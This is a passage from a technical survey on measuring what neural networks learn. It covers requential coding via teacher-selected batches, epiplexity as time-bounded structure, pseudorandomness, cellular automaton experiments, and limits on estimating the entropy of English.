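$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + 2\log_2\left(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right) + 5.21 \text{ bits}$$

For the coin, this is 31 bits plus at most about 15 of overhead, or 46 bits in place of 912.

Better codes could save only part of the overhead. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves an upper bound of I + log2(I + 2) + 1 bits on the least possible cost, where I is the mutual information between the sender's input and the sample. If P is the average of the Qs for all the inputs the sender might have, I is the average KL divergence over those inputs. For I = 31 bits, the bound is about 37 bits. Hill, Alajaji and colleagues (2026), in *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative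 Entropy Coding*, show that some cases need almost that much and that plain rejection sampling can come within 1.44 bits of the minimum. The receiver has the same random numbers as the sender, so it can work out how likely each candidate was to be chosen. A code based on those probabilities is much shorter than one that treats the chosen candidate's number as arbitrary.

Those codes assume that the receiver knows how likely each possible Q is. In requential coding, the receiver knows nothing about Q, so Qiu and colleagues use the simpler code and accept the larger overhead.

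Relative entropy coding can also transmit weights directly. The bits-back argument gives a true message length for noisy weights only if the sender also transmits the labels. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) removed that condition by having the receiver generate candidate sets of weights from P and the sender transmit the number of one that is approximately a sample from Q. On two small image classifiers, the method gave better accuracy for a given file size than earlier compression methods. It still requires a good choice of P for the weights, which was the weak point of the variational codes.

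### Training a student on its own selected samples

Requential coding applies the same trick to training data. It uses two generative models. The student is the model that the message will describe. The teacher trains on real data, and only the sender has it. The two sides first agree on the student's starting weights, its training rule, the batch size, the number of steps and a random seed. They then repeat these steps:

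1. The current student defines a numbered list of candidate batches, which both sides can generate.
2. The sender uses the teacher to choose one, so that the chosen batch is distributed like a sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the number of that batch.
4. The receiver regenerates the batch from its number, without having to generate the earlier candidates.
5. Both sides train their copies of the student on the batch, so the copies stay identical.

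Between rounds, the sender can train the teacher further on real data. The message never includes the teacher or any real data.

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Here the student learns to imitate the teacher, although every batch it trains on came from its own output. Training on unselected samples of its own output would not, on average, move the student's weights in any direction. The student therefore learns from how the samples were selected, and that selection is all the message has to encode.

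Summing the bound over all steps gives the code length for the whole student:

$$\sum_{t}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t) + 2\log_2\left(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)\right) + 5.21\right]$$

where Q_t and P_t are the teacher's and the student's distributions over a whole batch at step t. Neither the number of weights nor the entropy of the data appears in it. Suppose that the coin student matches the teacher exactly after training on its first record. From then on, the sender always accepts the first candidate, and the message "1" takes one bit. Ten records of 1,000 tosses would cost at most about 55 bits, compared with about 8,840 under the prequential code.

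A researcher who only wants the length of the message can skip the search for candidates and draw each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student. The researcher can then estimate the KL divergences from the probabilities that the teacher and student give to the batch. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues measured all their code lengths this way.

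They left out the overhead terms in most experiments, which is reasonable because their batches contained over 100,000 tokens. Suppose a student with 100 million weights took one bit per weight to encode, spread over 3,815 batches. Each message would average about 26,000 bits, at most about 35 of them overhead. The length of a message also varies with the random numbers, but for one model of this size they estimated the variation at under 1% of the total, with 99% probability.

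### Keeping the teacher close to the student

The code length depends on the teacher's intermediate models as well as its final one. In the coin example, the sender could start with a teacher at 0.65 and switch to 0.7 once the student has caught up. The two records would have KL divergences of 7.6 and 8.1 bits, which together are about half of the 31 bits for a single jump, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between the models. Even with the overhead of a second message, the bound falls from 46 bits to 39. To keep the code short, the teacher should stay only far enough ahead for the student to learn from it.

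Qiu and colleagues started with a teacher that has the same design and starting weights as the student, so that the KL divergence begins at zero. They then added two refinements.

Teacher smoothing replaces the teacher's current weights with a moving average of its recent weights. A network's weights jitter from one training step to the next, and without smoothing the message would have to be longer for the student to follow the jitter.

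Iso-loss projection relies on many different models having the same loss. At intervals, the sender pauses the student, resets the teacher to a copy of the student, and trains this copy on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher is usually closer to the student than the old one was. Nothing has to be sent during the pause because the student isn't training, but the teacher uses extra real data.

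### Code lengths for text and image models

The main comparison used transformers with about 100 million weights each, the type of network behind most language models. Each trained for 2 billion tokens on one of three data sets: web text split into characters, web text split into the usual word pieces, and small greyscale images with one token per pixel.

The prequential code took more bits than storing every weight at 32 bits, so it was useless as a description of the model. The requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token, less than 0.2 bits per training token. It took less than 4 bits per weight on all three data sets, and far less on the character text and the images. Subtracting the final model's code length for the same data from the prequential total gave an estimate that was also well above the requential code length. Smoothing and projection shortened the requential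 code further without raising the student's loss.

Four bits per weight is the natural baseline because it is about the lowest precision at which a finished model can be stored without much damage. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes rounding to 4 bits with the best methods as nearly lossless and reports a sharp drop in quality below that. Qiu and colleagues assumed in their comparison that rounding to 4 bits loses no quality, which favours the baseline. In *Linger and Lose* (2026), small models trained to store facts had a capacity score of about 1.7 when their weights were rounded to 8 bits, less than 0.2 at 4 bits, and zero below that.

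Language model developers often train on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. At this ratio, the requential code was close to 1 bit per weight long, or about one bit for every 20 tokens of training data. The number of bits per weight also fell steadily as the models grew. Qiu and colleagues use this result to prove bounds on how well such models generalise.

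### Larger models and ensembles

Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss. They trained models of 1.7 million to 247 million weights on the character text and the images, and models of up to 1 billion weights on the other text. They then measured how many bits each model had needed by the time it reached the final loss of the smallest one. The number fell as the models grew, to well below one bit per weight.

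Larger models learn more from each example, so they reach a given loss with less help from the teacher. The extra weights add almost nothing to the message, because it contains only the training script and the selected batch numbers.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, gave the same result. Qiu and colleagues trained one, two, four or eight networks of 77 million weights, starting from different random weights. All the networks in an ensemble trained on the same selected batches, so a single message could rebuild them all. The averaged predictions were less noisy and so stayed closer to the teacher's, and larger ensembles reached the final loss of a single network with shorter codes.

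Part of the advantage may come from computation. The receiver has to retrain the student, so decoding a larger model uses more computation. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small models could be compressed further with more computation, such as by using a larger model to encode the training data. Their experiments therefore show that the functions large models learn have short descriptions, but they do not show that small models with the same loss are more complex.

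### Ranking data sets by what a model learns from them

The code can also be used to compare data sets. Qiu and colleagues trained models in a single pass through 5 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Uniformly random strings and trivially repeating strings gave short codes, images gave much longer ones, and text gave the longest. The length of the prequential code hardly distinguished random strings, images and text, because most of it in each case was the entropy of the data. The code length from rounding the weights depends mainly on the size of the model, whatever the data.

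The images had a higher entropy than the text, yet the models learned less from them. Qiu and colleagues interpret the code length as a measure of learnable structure, which connects this measure to epiplexity, the subject of the next section. The ranking applies only to this type of model, trained on this amount of data. A model that found regularities in images more easily might need fewer bits to reach the same loss, or it might find more regularities and need more bits.

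### Encoding time, distillation and forgetting

Nobody is likely to send a large model this way, because finding a suitable candidate takes about 2^KL attempts. Ordered random coding, which Theis and Ahmed (2021) introduced in *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples*, needs that many and produces only approximate samples from the teacher. With 26,000 bits per message, the search would be infeasible. Flamich and Gündüz note that every general method that picks from a list of samples needs at least exponentially many samples on average, although faster methods exist for some special distributions.

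The sender can shorten the search by splitting each batch into smaller blocks, but each block needs its own message, which adds overhead. The table shows the trade-off for the 1,000 coin tosses.

| Tosses per message | Bits in total (at most) | Tosses the sender has to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | about 2.4 trillion |
| 100 | 124 | about 8,700 |
| 10 | 630 | about 1,200 |

The slow search doesn't matter for measuring a model's complexity, because a code of the stated length exists even if finding it would take longer than the age of the universe. The receiver needs only about as long to decode it as ordinary training takes.

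The dependence on a training run is a more serious restriction. The message describes the student exactly, but the teacher only as closely as the student imitates it. To measure an existing model, a researcher has to distill it into a new student. If only the finished model is available, it starts out far ahead of an untrained student, so the early batches take many bits to encode. Qiu and colleagues point out that rounding the weights also changes a model's predictions, so both methods describe an approximation. Rounding, however, needs only the finished weights.

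The code length also never decreases during training. If the student learns something and later forgets it, the message still contains the bits used to teach it. Qiu and colleagues regard removing this forgotten information as an open problem.

### Code length as an upper limit on content

The shortest description of the student can be no longer than a requential message plus the short training script. A short code is therefore strong evidence that the student contains little information. For example, it shows that the models trained on random strings had learned almost nothing.

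A long code is weaker evidence than a short one, because a shorter code might exist. The coin's bias takes about 5 bits to state with useful precision, but the requential message that moves the student from 0.6 to 0.7 takes up to 46. Much of that length comes from teaching by example instead of stating the number. Smoothing and projection also shortened the transformers' codes without making their predictions worse, so part of the original length must have come from the route the teacher took. Nobody knows how much further a better teacher could shorten them. The figures for text and images are both upper limits, so the higher figure for text would be conclusive only if both limits were about equally loose.

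The code length also depends on what the sender and receiver share at the start. If the student began with weights already trained on English, the message would cover only what it learned afterwards. The seed matters less, because another seed would lead to a different student that is about as good and has a code of similar length. The length therefore measures how many bits it takes to reach some student of that quality, not to specify one particular set of weights.

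The message does not show what the student knows, either. Like a prequential code, it has no separate part for the model. Each number selects a whole batch, and its effect depends on everything the student has already learned, so a reader cannot tell which bits hold a particular fact.

Training data known to be random give a lower limit on the code's length. Random labels are almost incompressible, so a network that has memorised them must contain nearly all of their bits. No comparable argument exists for ordinary text, because nobody knows how much of it a shorter program could predict.

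## Structure and randomness for an observer with limited computing power

Some data can be produced by a very short program that is useless for predicting them. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a machine learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a short seed as the encryption key. A small program that contains the seed can reproduce a million bits of this output, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity is a tiny fraction of a million bits, and its sophistication can't be higher. Without the seed, the output looks like a record of coin tosses. The held-out loss of a network trained on it would stay at 1 bit per digit, however long the training lasted.

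A pseudorandom generator is a fast function G that stretches a seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of k) can distinguish the output from coin tosses with at most a negligible advantage ε(k), which shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit of the output from the earlier bits noticeably better than chance. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

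### V-information

One way to include the observer's limits is to list the predictors the observer can use. Xu and colleagues did this in 2020 with V-information, where V is a chosen family of predictors. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest expected code length that any member of the family achieves:

$$H_V(Y\mid X) = \min_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{f(Y\mid X)}\right]$$

The V-information that X carries about Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces the V-entropy of Y, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

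Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y records whether they matched. The tosses determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. Let V contain only predictors that add up a weight for each head and turn the total into a probability. Y is independent of each toss alone, and the best such predictor always answers 50%, so the V-information is zero. If the predictor is instead told whether the coins matched, the V-information rises to 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information can't increase this way, because processing a message never adds to its mutual information with another variable.

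Finzi and colleagues object that V-entropy limits the computation needed to use a predictor but not the computation needed to find it, so finding the best member of the family may take far more training than is feasible. V-information also measures the bits a predictor saves, like the 119 bits that the coin model saved on 1,000 tosses, and not how many bits the predictor itself contains.

### The definition of epiplexity

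In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed putting a time limit on the two-part code. Among all programs that run within T steps, they take the one that minimises the total description:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Captured information here means the epiplexity S_T(X), which is the length of the program in bits, |P*|. The residual is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which is the expected code length of the data under P*. X is a random variable, usually a whole data set, and the expectation is over the data sets that the source could have produced. If two programs tie, P* is the shorter one.

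The sum of the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy is never less than the Shannon entropy of X, and a longer time limit never increases the sum. It also never exceeds n bits by more than a constant, because the program "all n-bit strings are equally likely" is always available. For coin tosses, that program is the best, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is n. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both are small constants.

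A program must be able to compute the probability of any given string and draw a sample from its own distribution, both within the time limit. A blog post by kothasuhas (2025), *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, uses the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every string and keeping those that pass, but it would be far too slow to produce samples because almost every string is nonsense. A program that wrote valid theorems quickly would probably have to contain a good deal of mathematics, so the theorems would have a higher epiplexity under a time limit than without one.

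Finzi and colleagues show that sophistication stops being useful if complexity is measured by the shortest fast program. Sophistication normally rules out a general-purpose interpreter as the model because an interpreter runs forever on some inputs. With a time limit, one can add a timer that stops the interpreter, so it halts on every input. This short program can then serve as the model for every string, which gives all strings the same tiny sophistication. Epiplexity avoids this because its models must assign probabilities. Finding a string's probability under the timed interpreter would in general require running every possible input to see which ones print the string.

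### How the split depends on the clock and the seed

Suppose a pseudorandom generator, whose program is c bits long, produces a million-bit string X from a 256-bit seed. The table shows the split between structure and randomness in three situations.

| Seed | Time limit | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and random for each string | Too short to try every seed | A small constant | About 1,000,000 |
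| New and random for each string | Long enough to try all 2^256 seeds | About c | 256 |
| The same for every string | Long enough to run the generator | About 256 + c | 0 |

A program with unlimited time can compute each string's exact probability by trying every seed, so only the choice of seed is unpredictable. Under a realistic time limit, all million bits count as noise, as they would for any learner.

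The last row shows a gap in the definition, which limits the time spent running a program but not the time spent searching for it. If the seed never changes, the best program stores it, and the definition counts 256 bits of structure that no learner could extract from the data. Finzi and colleagues say their single time limit covers both training and use, which they see as an advantage over V-entropy. Their practical estimates do count the operations spent on training, but the formal definition counts them only if the program itself does the training.

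### Theorems about noise, order and structure

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output is almost all noise to an observer limited to polynomial time. Writing U_k for a random seed of k bits, they show that

$$n-2-n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n+c, \qquad S_{\text{poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c+n\varepsilon(k)$$

The term nε(k) is negligible, and c is a constant unrelated to the generator's length.

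The proof relies on the fact that any good compressor can serve as a test for randomness. A program saves at least t bits on a string of n bits if it gives the string a probability of 2^−(n−t) or more. Its probabilities add up to 1, so it can do this for at most 2^(n−t) strings. A record of n coin tosses is one of these strings with probability at most 2^−t. If pseudorandom strings were among them noticeably more often, the program could quickly tell the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. A fast program can therefore save at most about 2 bits on average. The program and the data encoded with it can't together exceed n bits by more than a constant, so the program itself must be very short.

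A deterministic computation can therefore increase time-bounded entropy. The generator's output has at least n − k more bits of it than the seed, apart from a constant and the negligible term nε(k). In the example, the generator turns about 256 bits of unpredictable information into about a million. Shannon entropy can't increase this way, and Kolmogorov complexity can increase only by the length of the generator's program. The theorem covers only noise, so it doesn't show that computation can create structure. Finzi and colleagues also show that if a short, fast program undoes a one-to-one function, applying the function can't raise the total of the two parts by much more than that program's length. They conclude that people who make synthetic training data should avoid functions that are easy to undo.

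The order of prediction matters too, if one-way permutations exist. These are one-to-one scramblings of n-bit strings that are easy to compute and hard to undo. Let X be a random string and Y its scrambled version. Shannon's theory gives a total of n bits in either order. For a polynomial-time observer, the difference

$$\left[H_{\text{poly}}(Y)+H_{\text{poly}}(X\mid Y)\right]-\left[H_{\text{poly}}(X)+H_{\text{poly}}(Y\mid X)\right]$$

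grows faster than any multiple of log2 n. Either string takes about n bits if it comes first. When X comes first, a fast program can compute Y, which then takes almost no bits. When Y comes first, suppose a fast program gave the right X an average probability of 1/n^c, for some fixed c. Anyone could then undo the scrambling with that chance of success by sampling from the program, which contradicts the assumption. The right X must therefore take more than c log2 n bits on average, whatever c is, once n is large enough.

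The corresponding result for structure is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. Finzi and colleagues build them from a keyed function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Each string is an input x followed by its output, with the same key used for every string. A program that stores the key predicts the output perfectly from x. Any one short program can predict well for only a tiny fraction of the possible keys, because otherwise it could tell the function's outputs from random ones. There are few enough short programs that for some key none of them predicts well.

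Finzi and colleagues call logarithmic growth very modest, and it is much slower than the power-law growth they estimate for natural data. The growth is logarithmic because the proof assumes only that the chance of breaking the function is negligible. If that chance were exponentially small, the same counting would give growth as a power of n. A more basic weakness is that the proven structure is a secret key, which no efficient learner could be expected to recover from examples. The proof therefore relies on the gap in the last row of the seed table, and it gives little evidence about the kind of structure a network might learn from text.

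### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All the cells update at once, and each new value depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. Those three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 256 possible rules.

They used rows of 64 cells and ran the rule for 1,000 steps from a random start to get past the initial transition. They then trained transformers of various sizes to predict the row 48 steps later. Both quantities are conditional on the starting row, which the model is given as input. The data set contained 100 million tokens, counting only the predicted cells.

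| Rule | When a cell's next value is 1 | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour is 0 | Quickly reaches its floor | Low | Low |
| 30 | Either the left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour is, but not both | Makes no progress | Low | Maximal |
| 54 | Either the cell is 1, or at least one of its neighbours is, but not both | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

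Rule 15 copies each cell's left neighbour and flips it. On a ring of cells, 48 steps shift the pattern 48 places to the right and the flips cancel out, so the network only has to learn to copy from a fixed distance. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide and interact, and a network can learn to predict many of them. The three programs that generate the data are almost identical, yet one produces data that look trivial, another data that look random, and the third data that look richly structured.

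These results match intuition but don't follow from the definition. A program of a few lines can apply any of the three rules 48 times to the 1.6 million rows in the data set, which takes about 5 billion cell updates. A network with 100,000 weights needs about 20 trillion operations to predict the same rows once. Given as much computing time as the network uses, the shortest two-part code for every rule is the few-line program, which has a small constant epiplexity and zero time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues call the output of rule 30 intractable to predict with limited computation, but it is intractable only for the networks they trained.

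The study measured what a transformer learns by gradient descent when it has to give the final row directly. A footnote in the study allows for a version of epiplexity restricted to models that a given architecture and training method can reach. The automaton results fit this version much better than the general definition. In a separate experiment with rule 54, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows abruptly became the better choice above a certain amount of computing power, probably because they had learned the short solution.

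### Predicting rule 30 backwards

To illustrate the theorem about order, Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on pairs of rows eight steps of rule 30 apart. The networks' loss reached the Shannon entropy, the lowest possible loss, when the earlier row came first, but stayed above it at every row length tested when the later row came first. Finzi and colleagues chose rule 30 because they consider it a plausible one-way function, although they note that it differs from those used in cryptography.

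Eight steps of rule 30 are easy to undo. If a is a cell's left neighbour, b the cell itself and d its right neighbour, the new value is a XOR (b OR d), where XOR gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Rearranging gives a = new value XOR (b OR d). Guessing two adjacent cells of the earlier row therefore determines the rest, one by one, moving left around the ring. The guess gives a valid predecessor if the values still match on returning to the two guessed cells. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four possible predecessors, and at most 65,536 possible ancestors eight steps back. A short program can list them quickly, whatever the length of the row.

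The persistent gap thus comes from transformers and how they train, and is not evidence that rule 30 is one-way. The theorem doesn't depend on rule 30 being one-way, since it holds for any one-way permutation. The experiment is still evidence that the order of the data changes what real networks can predict. Finzi and colleagues also found an order effect in records of chess games, and cite earlier work in which language models predicted English better from left to right than in reverse.

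### Text, chess and images

Nobody knows a few-line program that generates natural data, so neural networks are the best available way to search for short descriptions of it. Finzi and colleagues measure computing time in arithmetic operations. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and using it to encode a data set of M tokens takes about 2NM. For a fixed number of operations, they look for the N and D that give the shortest total description.

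They applied this to character-level English web text, chess game records and 32 × 32 greyscale images, using requential codes for the models. The budget was 6 × 10^18 operations, and the largest models had 160 million weights. Each kind of data had 5 billion tokens according to the main text and appendix, but 1 billion according to one caption. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total for all three.

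For larger data sets, they used published scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the loss of many training runs. In these formulas, the part of the loss due to limited training data falls as (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for each kind of data. With unlimited computing power, the best training set is as large as the data set to be encoded. One more training token lengthens the model's description by D times the resulting drop in loss, and shortens the encoded data by M times the same drop, so more training pays off until D equals M. The epiplexity is then

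$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,M^{1-\beta}$$

which is the EDL of a very large model after M tokens. The table applies the formula to their fitted constants, for a trillion tokens of each kind.

| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in word pieces | 90 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 0.15% |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 0.3% |
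| Video, in learned codes | 7 | 0.4% |

Learned codes replace small patches of a picture with entries from a fixed list. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these codes raise epiplexity by letting the model concentrate on larger-scale structure. They found that text also had the highest epiplexity at a budget of 10^25 operations, about what it took to train Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

Text has much higher epiplexity than images under both estimators, so the difference is probably real for transformers. The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. A token is a character in one comparison, a word piece in another and a pixel in a third, so equal numbers of tokens are not comparable amounts of data. The formula also gives higher epiplexity to data that a model learns more slowly, and slow learning can come from the model's design as well as from rich data.

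### Ties and borderline regularities

The split between structure and noise can be unstable even when the total description length is stable. Suppose that every string from a source begins with the same 1,000 patternless bits and continues with fresh coin tosses. If the data set is a single string, a program that stores those bits is about 1,000 bits longer but shortens the encoding of the data by 1,000 bits, so the total is nearly the same either way. Under the tie-breaking rule, the shorter program is chosen, and the shared bits count as noise. If the data set contains two such strings, storing the shared bits shortens the encoding by 2,000 bits, and the epiplexity jumps from almost nothing to about 1,000 bits.

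Near the break-even point, small details determine what counts as structure and what counts as randomness. Changing the programming language changes the shortest total length by at most a constant, but a few bits' difference in the space needed to store a list could move all 1,000 digits from one category to the other. Sophistication is just as sensitive to its tolerance. Epiplexity has no tolerance to choose, but it is still sensitive to small details.

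Averaging over possible data sets does help with a different problem. In Kolmogorov's theory, a program can memorise accidental details of the data without changing the total description length. When the data set is random, a program that stores one particular record does badly on all the others, so memorising accidental details increases the average total.

For natural data, the jumps should mostly average out, because a large text contains regularities of every strength, and at any one size only a few are near the point where describing them takes as many bits as they save. In the fitted curve for text, doubling the data multiplies the epiplexity by about 1.6. An epiplexity value therefore means little without the data set size and time limit.

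### How far to trust the estimates

According to Finzi and colleagues, the loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one because it approximates a requential code whose teacher is fully trained from the start, which makes the messages long. They found that the two estimates were well correlated across their data sets, particularly within groups of similar data, but warn that this isn't guaranteed in general. They recommend the loss curve for rough rankings, since it needs only an ordinary training run, and the requential code, which is usually 2 to 10 times slower, for more accurate values.

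They list other sources of error. They searched only transformers trained in one way, tried a limited set of model sizes and settings, and smoothed the results to remove artefacts of that limited search. They expect these errors to be minor in most cases and unlikely to reverse a ranking when the gap between two data sets is large. This is reasonable for text and images, but for rule 30 the restriction to transformers raises the time-bounded entropy from zero to its maximum. The answer for natural data would change in the same way if someone found a short, fast program that predicted them well, but nobody has.

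### Follow-up studies

Researchers hoped that epiplexity would help them choose training data, on the theory that a model with more structure in it has more to reuse on new tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues called this link "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They trained a separate model of 124 million weights on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, and compared the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity with average accuracy on seven tasks that the models had not been trained for. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five points, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.99. They left out the smaller parts because models would have had to read them several times, and the estimate assumes that each token is new.

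Su and colleagues also built a method that predicts which kind of text will add the most epiplexity next and samples more of it. The rival method, ADO, favours text on which the loss is falling quickly. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks for three training runs per method.

| Model size (weights) | No selection | ADO | Epiplexity-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
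| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The lead over ADO is well within the variation between runs for the smaller model. It is half a percentage point for the larger model, which exceeds that variation. But both methods are designed for similar goals, so this is weak evidence for epiplexity in particular.

Other papers treat epiplexity more cautiously. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applied the loss-curve estimate to models that train on their own output, in small experiments that it describes as diagnostic rather than exhaustive. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), a network would need a signal for each batch that takes little compute to train on epiplexity directly, and neither estimator naturally provides one.

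*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides the clearest test of the estimate as a ranking tool. It used small programs to generate synthetic training data and estimated each program's epiplexity by making one pass with a fresh network of 0.69 million weights through 40,000 streams of output. Models trained on higher-epiplexity data did better on Wikipedia text after further training (rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity, a measure of loss for which lower is better). The final loss on the synthetic data was barely correlated with perplexity on Wikipedia (−0.08). The estimate was much less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of the three automated searches for better programs, the program kept after the fifth round had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final program gave better models.

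## The residual: noise and structure the model missed

Finzi and colleagues estimate that, for a trillion tokens of text, about 3% of the total description is in the model and 97% is in the residual. Part of the residual is noise, which no model can remove, and the rest is structure that a better model would learn. Held-out loss, the measure used here, gives only the sum of the two, per token or per character.

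### Calibrated models can miss structure

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that a calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions. That loss can still include structure the model missed. They give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency, which is perfectly calibrated.

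Take a source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1. This model gives each digit 50% and is right half the time, so its loss is 1 bit per digit, although the entropy rate is zero. For a calibrated model,

$$L = H(Y\mid X) + I(Y;X\mid q_X)$$

where X is the context, Y the next token and q_X the model's prediction. The last term is the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction leaves out. Large language models are already close to calibrated. For 45 public models, correcting the confidence of the predictions lowered the loss by less than 0.34%, so calibration reveals almost nothing about how much structure they still miss.

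### An upper limit on entropy, and no lower one

KL divergence is never negative, so any model's held-out loss is an upper bound on the entropy. This loss is easy to measure precisely. If no single loss exceeds F bits, the average over N independent samples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million samples, a maximum loss of 20 bits and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.033 bits.

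There is no comparable lower limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number that lies below the entropy with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source. They prove that this number is at most

$$\log_2(2kN^2)$$

bits with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k, for any k of at least 2 and N of at least 50. For a million articles and k = 100, that is 47.5 bits per article. At 1 bit per character, an article of 5,000 characters has an entropy of about 5,000 bits, so the method could certify less than 1% of it.

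The proof replaces the source with a simpler one that looks the same:

1. Rank everything the source can produce by probability, and keep the kN² most likely outputs.
2. Replace all the others with just kN² outputs that share the remaining probability equally. The new source has at most 2kN² outputs, so its entropy is at most log2(2kN²).
3. Draw N samples from either source. Rare outputs almost never appear twice, so the pattern of repeats is the same for both.
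4. The method has to work for the new source too, so it must return a low number there. It can't tell the sources apart, so it returns a low number for the original as well.

For example, suppose writers have produced 100 trillion articles, and a publisher sends out one of these at random each time. The entropy is at most 46.5 bits per article. Someone who receives a million articles has about a 0.5% chance of seeing one twice, and otherwise has no evidence that the writers are not composing each article afresh. Reading the articles doesn't help, because real writers wrote them all. (A pseudorandom generator creates the same problem with a short seed instead of a stockpile.)

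Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating it by training two models, one that sees the other variable and one that doesn't, and subtracting their losses. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, while six methods based on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62. The estimate can be too high or too low, because each loss is only an upper bound on the entropy it estimates. For shuffled pairs of news articles, which should share no information, the estimate was −2.4 bits.

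The theorem covers only methods that assume nothing about the source. Every estimate of the entropy of text therefore relies on some assumption.

### Guessing games and long contexts

Shannon assumed that people who know a language predict it nearly as well as possible. He had them guess each letter of a text until they were right, and used the number of guesses to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy. The upper bound holds for any guesser, but the lower bound holds only for an ideal one. Mahoney (2006) reports in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that Shannon estimated the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character.

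In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) replayed the game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's limits. On web text, the code length kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, though Shannon had thought that longer contexts would help little. Poems needed more bits per character, and their code length seemed to level off.

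Three of the four models had almost identical code lengths beyond 1,000 characters. That could mean the code lengths are near the entropy, or that transformers trained on similar text miss the same things. In a separate test that used no model, Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters in the text and found small but significant mutual information between characters thousands of places apart. As one of the models trained, its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. The residual of a partly trained model therefore contains a good deal of long-range structure.

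*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the entropy of the next token falls as a power of the context length. If so, any figure for "the entropy of English" must come with a context length. Scheibner and colleagues think the entropy per character may eventually fall to zero.

Two other estimates from 2026 are close to Shannon's:

- *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language model loss of 3.69 bits per token. At 3 to 4 characters per token, this is 0.92 to 1.23 bits per character.
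- *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits per character for English books, using counts of what follows each string of characters instead of a language model.

The second method first removes capitals, digits and punctuation, which leaves less to predict. Counting also tends to give estimates that are too low, because a context that occurs only a few times looks more predictable than it is.

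### The constant in scaling laws

For a model with N weights trained on D tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla language model in 2022, used the scaling law

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As N and D grow without limit, only E remains, so people often treat E as the entropy of the text. Doing so assumes the formula stays accurate far beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

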